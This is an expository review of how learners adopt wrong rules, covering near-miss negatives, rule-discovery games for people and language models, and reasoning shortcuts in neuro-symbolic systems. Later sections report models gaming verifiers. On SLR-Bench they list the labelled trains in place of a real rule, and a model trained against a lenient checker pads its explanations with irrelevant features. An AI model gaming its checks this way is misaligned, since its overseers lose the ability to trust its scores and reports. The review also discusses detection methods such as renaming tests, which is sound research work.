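ARC-Challenge is a better test. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) trained T5, an older language model, on the answer options without the questions. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, but on ARC it scored about the same as always choosing the most common answer letter. Simple patterns in the wording of ARC's options therefore seem to be little help in finding the right answer. T5 had less pretraining than Mistral, though, so Mistral might pick up subtler cues that depend on world knowledge.

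One of Hamdan and Yuret's own comparisons bears on this more directly. They trained the negative head on three kinds of wrong answer:

- wrong options from the same question, such as "salt water"
- wrong options from other ARC questions, such as "reduce the energy requirements"
- endings from HellaSwag, such as "is playing the piano"

The first two kinds come from the same pool of wrong options, so they have the same style. If style explained the whole gain, they should have worked equally well. Options from the same question worked better, so the relation between question and answer must matter too.

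The effect of the HellaSwag endings is harder to explain. They resemble neither ARC's wrong options nor sensible answers to a science question, yet training with them gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 66% for training on correct answers alone. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) suggest a possible reason in *Surface Form Competition*. A language model may give an option a high probability because its wording is common, not because it answers the question. They correct for this by adjusting each option's score for how probable the option already is in that kind of task.

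A head trained on irrelevant endings may learn to ignore the question. Its score would then mostly reflect how common the wording is, and subtracting that score would roughly reproduce Holtzman and colleagues' correction. That could account for about 4 of the 15 points gained on ARC-Challenge without any learning about wrong answers. The remaining 11 points depend on more relevant negatives, and Hamdan and Yuret's explanation is more convincing for those.

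One could test this by removing the questions at test time and having both heads score the options alone. If accuracy stayed near 81%, the heads would be responding to the options themselves. Hamdan and Yuret do not report this test.

### Choosing the training data and the test

A designer who wants a network to drop a shortcut can start by raising the share of near misses. The share needed depends on how readily the network uses the alternative feature, so it is better to train at several shares, as Warstadt and colleagues did, and look for the point where the network's answers to probe items change.

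If near misses are scarce, the designer can give each one more weight in the loss. A weight of 10 makes a 1% share count like 9%, and a weight of 99 makes it count like half the data. But weighting has the same effect as repeating the same items, which encourages the learner to memorise them, so a hundred different red circles are more useful than ten with ten times the weight.

Some methods try to find the right weights for training examples automatically. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of an example if its gradient points away from the direction that would improve the model on a separate validation set. The designer doesn't have to name the shortcut, but someone has to supply a validation set that follows the true rule, and building one takes much the same work as collecting near misses.

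Their tests used a network of about 3.2 million parameters on artificial tasks, such as deciding whether two numbers add up to at least 10. For that task, the shortcut depended only on whether the first number was at least 5. The shortcut determined 70% of the training labels and the true rule determined 30%, so most labels were wrong where the two disagreed. A network that follows the shortcut there is fitting its data, so the tests measure how well it copes with wrong labels more than whether it learns from rare but correct negatives.

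The variety of near misses matters as much as their number. They should break the shortcut in several ways, and the training set should include positives that resemble each kind of near miss. Otherwise the network may learn to reject everything that looks like that kind, as BERT did with passive sentences. If the rule is "red and square", the designer could add red circles, red triangles and blue squares in many sizes and textures, along with red squares that vary as much.

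The final test should include both near misses of a kind absent from the training data and equally unfamiliar positives, so that stored exceptions don't help. The designer should also train a second network without near misses and give it the same test, just as a prompted model should be retested without near misses in its prompt.

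## When the learner chooses its own examples

In many rule-discovery games, the learner chooses items and is told whether each one fits the rule. Researchers often use these games to study whether people and models give up wrong rules. In most of the games, however, the tempting rule is narrower than the true one, so no negative example can disprove it.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and hearing whether each set fitted. They announced a rule when they felt highly confident. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the most common first announcement was some version of "numbers that increase by two".

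| Triple the student asks about | Type of test for "increases by two" | Answer | Effect on "increases by two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Positive | Yes | Survives |
| 6, 4, 2 | Negative | No | Survives |
| 1, 2, 7 | Negative | Yes | Rejected |

The rule "increases by two" is too narrow, so a learner can reject it only by trying an example that the rule excludes (a negative test) and getting a yes. Wason points out that a negative example such as 6, 4, 2 can't reject it, because 6, 4, 2 breaks "increases by two" as well as the true rule.

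Six students got the rule right the first time, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced anything. The six tried 8 triples on average before announcing, and the 22 tried fewer than 4. Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that were incompatible with the students' stated reasons to triples that were compatible. It averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the others, 15 of whom hadn't tried a single incompatible triple. After hearing that their rule was wrong, students still chose a next triple that fitted it more than half the time.

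The successful students also collected more negative examples, which made up 21% of their triples compared with 4% for the others. These negatives could not themselves have rejected the narrow rules. A student who tests triples outside a narrow rule will get both yeses and noes, and only a yes can reject that rule. Three different numbers in random order have a one in six chance of being in increasing order, so even careless tests of this kind would soon have produced a yes.

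### A version with word categories

FalsifyBench, a set of 100 guessing games by Bertolazzi and colleagues, applies Wason's design to word categories. In each game, the hidden category is "animal", "artifact", "body part", "food" or "plant", and the player sees three items from one of its subcategories. On each of up to 20 turns, the player either guesses the category or states its current rule and asks whether three new items all fit the hidden category. A second copy of the model that is playing answers.

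GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model without extended reasoning, won 41%. Reasoning didn't help the smallest models much. Qwen3.5-9B won only 21% and GPT-5-Nano won 12%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than the GPT models tested here.

In one of the games GPT-5.2-Chat won, the hidden category was "body part" and the opening items were sense organs: a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye.

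| Turn | Current rule or guess | Items tested | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised sensory organs | Electroreceptor, Jacobson's organ, ampullae of Lorenzini | Yes |
| 2 | Structures that detect specific stimuli | Retina, cochlea, neuron | No |
| 3 | Organs for senses beyond the usual five | Magnetoreceptor, infrared pit organ, taste bud | Yes |
| 4 | Guess: sensory organs or receptors | | Incorrect |
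| 5 | Sensory structures other than the main human ones | Retina, cochlea, olfactory epithelium | Yes |
| 6 | Structures involved in perception | Heart, kidney, lung | Yes |
| 7 | Guess: anatomical body parts | | Correct |

On turn 2, the model included a neuron as a negative test, and the answer was no. This negative example did not rule out "sensory organs", because that rule also excludes neurons. That result may even have made the rule look better. The verdict on turn 4 showed that the rule was wrong, but not whether it was too broad or too narrow. The yes to heart, kidney and lung on turn 6 showed that the category extended beyond the senses, and the model found the correct rule on the next turn.

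### What the models do with the answers

Bertolazzi and colleagues don't count how often models revise their rule sensibly after an answer that contradicts it, but one game that GPT-5.2-Chat lost shows how poorly a model can do this. The hidden category was "artifact" and the opening items were electrical devices. At first the model revised well. It widened its rule from devices with coils to electrical components, and then to physical objects in general, each time after learning that an item outside its rule belonged to the category.

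After hearing that "tangible physical objects" was incorrect, the model tried rules about syllables and letters. On turn 12 it tested "contains the letter o" with chair, car and computer. This was the right kind of test, and the answer, yes, refuted the rule because "chair" and "car" have no o. On the next turn the model guessed that rule anyway, writing that all three words contained the letter. It later got a yes for desk, sofa and lamp, but ran out of turns without guessing "man-made objects".

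Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini compare the stated rule with the hidden category at every test. For almost all the models, the rule was too narrow in more than half of the tests. The researchers also calculated how often a test contradicted the current rule, which ranged from 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.2-Chat had a rate of 49.5% but won more games than GPT-OSS-20B, so contradicting many rules isn't enough to find the right one.

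In lost games, the models' rules more often overlapped only partly with the hidden category. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of such rules was 27 percentage points higher in games it lost than in games it won. It also proposed at least one rule about spelling, sound or wording in 92% of its lost games. Game length partly explains the 92% figure, since a lost game lasts 20 turns and the model's wins took 5.6 on average.

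### Does negative testing cause success?

Across the 12 models, those that made a larger share of positive tests tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of −0.78). Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a regression to all 1,200 games, with terms for the share of positive tests, errors in the answers, and stable differences between models. Answer errors had no clear effect. They estimated that a typical model with no detected answer errors would win about 88% of games if it made no positive tests, 47% if half its tests were positive, and 10% if all of them were.

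These are predictions about games in which the models chose their own tests, so we can't infer from them what would happen if we made a model test differently. A more capable model may be better both at thinking of items outside its rule and at naming broad categories. The regression partly accounts for that, but it has no term for game difficulty. "Artifact" games had the lowest success rates and the highest shares of positive tests, which could produce a correlation between the two even within a single model. Each model also classified its own tests as positive or negative, so part of the difference between models may come from how accurately they did this.

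Stronger evidence requires changing how the model tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with number triples. They ran eleven set-ups, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two. In each of 80 games, the model alternated between stating a rule and testing a triple, for 45 rounds. They measured confirmation bias with Wason's ratio, here the number of tested triples that break the stated rule divided by the number that fit it. A ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive ones, and a lower ratio counts as more bias.

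Two prompts adapt methods that psychologists had used with people. The "Think-in-Opposites" prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The "Dual-Goal" prompt calls triples that fit the rule DAX and the rest MED, and asks the model to find a rule for each group. The table shows average success rates.

| Set-ups | Standard prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
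|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The games were the same under every prompt, so we can attribute the gains to the prompts. It is less certain that the prompts worked by producing more negative tests. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.54 and success from 41% to 61%, as the theory predicts. For QwQ-32B, success rose from 50% to 59% while the ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. In a shorter version of the game that listed the candidate rules, the same prompt more than doubled the ratio for Qwen3-14B, but success stayed at 79%. Turning on reasoning raised success but lowered the ratio for all three Qwen3 models. Think-in-Opposites also explains how to interpret the answers, which could help a model even if it makes no more negative tests than before.

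The benefit also depends on the rule. Dual-Goal's gains were largely concentrated in one kind of rule, although Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the gains overall were not. Averaged over the six reasoning set-ups, Dual-Goal raised success on rules about signs, such as "all negative", from 14% to 72%. On rules about number properties, such as "all prime", success fell from 65% to 57%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

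They also trained models to test differently without a special prompt. Qwen3-8B was trained on tests that the larger Qwen3-32B had made with the Think-in-Opposites prompt, and its success rate on new rules rose from 21% to 59%. Training on the larger model's ordinary tests raised it to 44%, so more than half of the gain came from learning from a larger model. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own Think-in-Opposites tests, also improved from 57% to 77% on a different game, in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller model showed no clear improvement on that game.

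### Choosing a test and using the answer

A learner can fail because it chooses poor tests or because it draws the wrong conclusion from the results. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) separated these two causes. The benchmark has 50 rules about three numbers and gives no opening example. The model can make up to 30 tests and then gets one guess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, found 14 of the 50 rules.

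The researchers then gave models the tests and answers that another model had collected for the same rule, and asked for the rule directly. OpenAI's o1-mini had found 13 rules in the full game, but it found 19 with tests collected by a version of GPT-4o. Its own tests had therefore limited how many rules it found, although this result doesn't show whether it had used too few negative ones.

An example from Banatt and colleagues shows that a negative test can also fail to reject a wrong rule. The hidden rule was that the numbers never increase from left to right, and o1-preview got a yes for 1, 1, 1. It then tried four more triples of equal numbers, got a yes for each, and guessed "all three are equal" with 21 tests left. Banatt and colleagues present this as confirmation bias, but after the first yes the model also tried 1, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, which are both negative tests for its guess. Both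 got a no because they increase. A test of 3, 2, 1 would have got a yes and rejected the guess.

WILT also has rules with the opposite difficulty. For the rule "the first two numbers add up to the third", nearly every triple gets the answer no, and a learner that never finds a yes may conclude that no triple fits.

Models can also misjudge when to announce a rule. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tested models on the card game Eleusis, where they played cards from a hand of 12 and tried to infer the rule from which cards the game accepted. In the version on the Hugging Face site, which covers 15 models and 26 rules, GPT-5.2 Pro found the rule in 97% of rounds but came fifth on points, because it waited an average of 4.6 turns before announcing a rule it already had right. Most other models lost more points by guessing too early. When models reported 80% confidence in a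 rule, it was often right only about 20% of the time.

Models also added conditions that the hidden rule lacked. In one round, the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed this along with requirements about suits. Extra conditions make a rule too narrow, and a model can reject such a rule only after seeing an accepted card that breaks them. Louapre did not analyse how the models chose their cards, so the study doesn't show whether they favoured positive tests.

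### Bias or sensible default?

Wason's result became a standard example of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is better understood as a positive test strategy, which is often sensible. When a concept and a guessed rule partly overlap and each covers a small, similar share of all items, a random positive test is much more likely than a random negative one to reject the rule. A learner that knows only that most things don't fit the concept should start with positive tests.

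Positive testing works poorly in Wason's game by design, because 2, 4, 6 suggests a rule much narrower than the true one and the students had no way of knowing that. The opening items in FalsifyBench also suggest too narrow a rule. A high share of positive tests in these games therefore shows that the strategy suits the game poorly, not necessarily that the learner has a general defect.

*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* adds that Wason's problem can be solved without a strategy of disconfirmation. For example, a student who wonders whether the rule might be "any increasing numbers" could try 1, 2, 7, hoping for a yes. That is a positive test of the broader rule and a negative test of "increases by two", so how we classify it depends on which rule we think the student currently holds. The same difficulty affects the studies of language models, because the rule a model states can vary. When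 Jhaveri and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for its rule again at the same point in a game, the new answer agreed with the original 82% of the time on average.

The case for bias is more convincing when a learner keeps making positive tests after a long run of yeses or after hearing that its rule is wrong, because it then has good reason to suspect that the rule is too narrow. In Wason's experiment, more than half of the triples people proposed right after hearing that their rule was wrong still fit that rule.

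### Games for rules that are too broad

Near-miss negatives are meant to make a learner drop a rule that is too broad, but none of these studies was designed to test whether learners do so. A game that tests this needs a hidden rule with a restriction that is easy to overlook. For example, if the rule is "birds that can fly" and the opening items are an eagle, a sparrow and a swallow, a learner could easily guess "birds".

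| Item tested | Type of test for "birds" | Answer | Effect on "birds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Positive | Yes | Survives |
| Dog | Negative | No | Survives |
| Penguin | Positive | No | Rejected |

Here a negative test can never reject the rule, and a positive test can reject it only if the player thinks of an unusual bird, such as a penguin. An examiner who treats positive tests as a sign of bias would penalise the player for asking about the penguin. The examiner should instead count the tests that could have rejected the current rule.

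Some existing games contain cases like this. When the hidden rule in Jhaveri and colleagues' experiment is "all prime" and the model guesses "all positive", testing 8, 6, 4 would show that the guess is wrong, but their ratio counts it as a confirming test. Eleusis has rules such as "red cards up to 7", for which "red cards" is a natural first guess and a red queen is a near miss. The existing Eleusis data include the player's rule and card for every turn, so researchers could look for these cases there.

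A new benchmark should mix games in which the tempting rule is too broad with games in which it is too narrow, so that a learner that always makes the same kind of test fails in about half of them. It should also have the learner ask about one item at a time, because in FalsifyBench a "no" means that at least one of three items doesn't fit, and the player can't always tell which.

To separate finding a near miss from using it, the examiner could intervene at a fixed turn while the player's rule is still "birds". The examiner would tell some players that a penguin doesn't fit the correct rule and others that a dog doesn't, then ask all of them about an ostrich.

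## Shortcuts that fit every label

Examples can't eliminate a wrong rule that fits all their labels, however carefully the designer chose the negatives. Suppose a learner sees four numbered objects. Objects 1 and 2 are red squares labelled "yes", and objects 3 and 4 are near misses labelled "no". The rule "object 1 or object 2" fits all four labels. More near misses wouldn't help, because the rule labels every other object "no".

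### Listing the examples

SLR-Bench is a benchmark of logic puzzles about trains, arranged in 20 levels of difficulty. The model receives facts about each train's cars, such as their colours, and is told which trains are eastbound (the positives) and which are westbound (the negatives). It has to write a logical rule for the eastbound trains. *SLR* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, defines a solution as a rule that, together with the facts, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so a rule that only lists the eastbound trains qualifies.

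In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that some models answer with such lists. They developed Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT) to detect these answers. A program renames every train and car, leaves attributes such as "red" unchanged, and checks the model's original answer against the renamed puzzle. Their smallest example has two trains.

| | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
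|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has car0, which is red; train1 has car1, which is blue | t1 has c1, which is red; t2 has c2, which is blue |
| Labels | train0 eastbound, train1 westbound | t1 eastbound, t2 westbound |
| "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" | Fits | Fits |
| "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" | Fits | Fails, because it leaves out t1 |

An answer counts as a shortcut if it fits the original puzzle but fails the renamed one. A list of examples is an extreme case of a rule that is too narrow, so rejecting it requires a positive example outside the list. Renaming provides one, so no one has to design a new train.

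Some lists were written as rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other cars it named individually. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the model to conceal what it was doing. A simpler explanation is that the model had to give a rule, and joining the cars with "or" is the easiest way to write a list as one.

Each model gave one answer to each of 1,000 test puzzles. Across all the models, Helff and colleagues report 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano alone produced 368 of them. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. (Totals from the paper's table differ from some of these figures by one.)

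The shortcuts greatly affect the scores. The last column below adds them back in to show what each model would have scored on the hardest 250 puzzles without the renaming check.

| Model | Solved after renaming | Shortcuts | Score without the renaming check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

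GPT-5-nano found almost no rules, but a checker that used only the original labels would have ranked it first. Stronger models have since replaced all the models tested.

Renaming catches only answers that mention particular objects. The rule "A train is eastbound if it has no blue car" fits both versions of the two-train puzzle. A long formula that identifies each train by its unusual features would also fit both, like the oversized formulas in INDUCTION. The examiner needs trains with new combinations of attributes to reject these rules.

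### Changing only the checker

Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training makes rewarded kinds of answers more likely. The models trained without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts.

This comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo-3 models that certainly had such training produced no shortcuts either, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of it, produced 13. The models without such training also wrote far less reasoning than most of the others, and GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts when it reasoned briefly.

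Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench and changed only the checker that gave the reward. One copy earned its reward on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones. Throughout training, they scored both copies out of 10 with both checkers.

For the copy rewarded on the original puzzles, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original puzzles kept rising while its score on the renamed ones levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points after 500 steps. For the copy rewarded on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. Training with a checker that accepts lists can therefore lead a model to write them, at least for one model of this size on one benchmark.

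A similar experiment with programming tasks had a different result. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write short programs. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing about a hundred extra tests. Many wrong programs passed the original tests, but the share of rewards going to programs that failed the extra tests did not grow over 400 training steps. In the main model family, the two groups ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other on new tasks.

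The difference may arise because one shortcut, listing the names, works on every train puzzle, whereas the mistakes that passed varied between programming tasks. Zhang found that the untrained models already made the same mistakes. A faulty checker may do more damage when one shortcut passes it on every task, but these two experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

A simple remedy for testing is to use both checkers. SLR-Bench now includes them, according to *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, a demonstration page from AIML-TUDA, the research group behind the method.

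### Right sums from misread digits

A second kind of shortcut arises in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with fixed logical rules. In a standard test, the network reads two pictures of handwritten digits and the rules add up its readings. The training labels give only the sums, so the network can misread the digits and still get the sums right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. They also call the digits "concepts", but this report uses "readings" to avoid confusion with the target rule.

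Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example with two training items. A picture of a 4 and a picture of a 5 have the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 have the label 5. The network reads each picture separately, so we can write r(4) for the value it gives to pictures of a 4. The labels require

r(4) + r(5) = 9 and r(3) + r(2) = 5.

The network can read a 4 as any of the ten digits, and that choice determines how it must read a 5. It can read a 3 as anything from 0 to 5, which determines how it must read a 2. So 10 × 6 = 60 sets of readings fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong. For example, the network could wrongly read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

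Negative labels on the same pairs add no information, because labeling a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9 already rules out 8. The table shows what effect other kinds of information would have.

| Information added | Sets of readings left |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A 5 and a 5 make 10 | 6 |
| A 5 and a 5 make 10, and a 5 and a 3 make 8 | 1 |
| The product of each original pair | 4 |
| One picture of a 5 labelled "5" | 6 |
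| One picture of a 5 labelled "5" and one of a 3 labelled "3" | 1 |

The pair of 5s is useful because the network has to read both pictures the same way, so each must count as 5. That fixes the reading of 4, and the sum of 5 and 3 then fixes the readings of 3 and 2. Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither their sum nor their product, and the same is true of 2 and 3. Marconato and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that adding the products as labels leaves only the intended readings.

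The full version of the test pairs each digit with every digit, including itself. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that this version is provably free of reasoning shortcuts.

### When every possible item still isn't enough

For some tasks, a shortcut fits even a complete set of labelled items as well as the intended rule does. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving system whose rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and vice versa, still stops whenever it should. Training it on every combination of the two wouldn't correct the mistake, because the swap never changes whether the system should stop. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would mistake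 a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

Sudoku has the same problem. Suppose the system is given 4 × 4 boards of handwritten digits, each labeled only as valid or invalid. Swapping all the 1s and 2s never changes whether a board is valid, and neither does any other rearrangement of the four digits. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements, so 24 ways of reading the handwritten digits fit the labels on every possible board, and only one of them is correct.

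The designer has to provide a different kind of label. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) gave their system one labelled picture of each digit and compared the system with an earlier method that had only whole-board labels.

| System | Boards judged correctly | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, board labels only | 76% | 32% |
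| New system, with one labelled picture per digit | 90% | 99% |

On a digit-sum task, the new system raised digit accuracy from 27% to 96%. The gain may not come entirely from the labelled pictures, because the two systems also differ in other ways. When Galván-López and colleagues removed the component that compares new pictures with the labelled ones, their system still read 90% of the Sudoku digits correctly.

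Labelling individual readings can be expensive in realistic tasks, so it helps to know in advance whether a task needs it. Before training a network, designers can use countrss, a program Marconato and colleagues describe, to estimate how many reasoning shortcuts a task allows. They can also train several networks and compare the readings. If the networks agree on the labels but disagree on the readings, the labels don't determine the readings. Agreement on the readings is weaker evidence that the labels do determine them, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

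### Enough information, but the wrong readings

A learner can also keep the wrong readings after the tie is broken. Takemura and Inoue tested this in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) with the digits 0 to 4, using the training pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1, but the other two let the network read a 2 as 2, 3 or 4 and adjust its readings of 3 and 4 to match. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) also reports these three possibilities.

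Adding the pair 0 + 2 leaves only the correct readings. Takemura and Inoue trained several systems with and without it, and then with 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 as well. The table gives digit accuracy.

| System | Four pairs | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, digit pairs written out | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, sums written as arithmetic | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
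| Takemura and Inoue's system | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

About 41% of the test digits are 0s and 1s, so the first three systems scored what we would expect if they read only those digits correctly. The extra pair was enough for one version of NeurASP but not the other, though the two differ only in how the program expresses addition.

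The last two systems had a different problem. Any complete set of readings that fits the original four sums gets 0 and 1 right, so it can't score far below 41%. These systems did score far below that, so they hadn't settled on any set of readings that fits, even a wrong one. Takemura and Inoue suggest that methods like Logic Tensor Networks can satisfy the rules with partial truth values, without ever settling on a digit. An examiner who saw only the low scores could easily mistake this fault in the learner for a bad choice of pairs.

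### Features that always occur together

A third kind of shortcut fits every label because the collection has no objects that distinguish it from the concept. Suppose the concept is "red", every red object in the collection is also striped and shiny, and no other object is striped or shiny. Any combination of the three features then picks out the same objects, so seven conjunctions fit every label (three with one condition, three with two, and one with all three). Adding more objects from the same collection will never separate them.

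The designer needs an object that breaks the pattern. A blue object that is striped and shiny, labelled "no", rules out "striped", "shiny" and "striped and shiny". Four rules remain, because every rule that includes "red" already excludes blue objects. Each of the six shortcuts requires stripes or shine, so a single plain, matt red object labelled "yes" rules out all of them, which no number of negatives could do here.

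Language models have found shortcuts of this kind in ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles made from coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as text, with a number for each colour. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rule as well as produce the new grid.

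In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated a rule that sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number, and removed the first two. Those happened to be the top and bottom objects in the example grids but not in the test grid, so the shortcut produced a wrong answer.

Another puzzle asked for the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the colour numbers that appeared least often and returned the second smallest. This gave the right answer on the test grid too, so a grader who looked only at the answer would have marked it correct. Changing the colour numbers in the test grid could easily expose this shortcut, much as renaming the trains exposes a rule that merely lists them.

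More test grids per puzzle also help to detect shortcuts. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, partly to catch models that rely on incidental colours or arrangements. The best of the open-weight models they tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

This gap doesn't show how often the models used shortcuts. A model that had learned every rule but had a 10% chance of error on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The new grids can also fail to expose a shortcut. Each puzzle's grids all come from one program, so if that program always places two features together, none of the ten grids can show which feature the model used.

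### Comparing stated rules with correct answers

Beger and colleagues read the stated rules for 480 ConceptARC test cases and sorted them into three classes: rules that captured the intended idea, rules that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and rules that didn't fit the examples.

With text input, medium reasoning effort and access to Python, OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid 75.6% of the time, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. Excluding those grids lowers its score to about 55%. The share of correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

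The comparison with people is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't base rules on the numbers that stand for colours.

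A model's stated rules can show either more or less ability than its answers do. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time but produced the right grid only 29.2% of the time. A grader who looked only at those grids would often have concluded that the model had missed a rule it had found.

A model may state a rule other than the one it used. To check for this, Beger and colleagues compared the stated rules with the grids, and the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined. But the rules varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 test cases three times, a model's rule stayed in the same class across all three runs only about 55% of the time. The overall proportions were stable, so the audit is more reliable for describing a model's overall behavior than for judging any one puzzle.

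Automatic grading of explanations can also be unreliable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used access-control policies for which a program can calculate exactly which features determine each decision. A checker that looked only at the decision scored the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

They then trained a model with a checker that rewarded it for naming enough features to determine the decision. The checker did not penalise irrelevant features, so the model began to list them. In one case it cited eight features when three were enough. On new policies, the checker's score ended at 0.94 out of 1, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. A checker for stated rules therefore has to penalise unnecessary conditions as well as missing ones.
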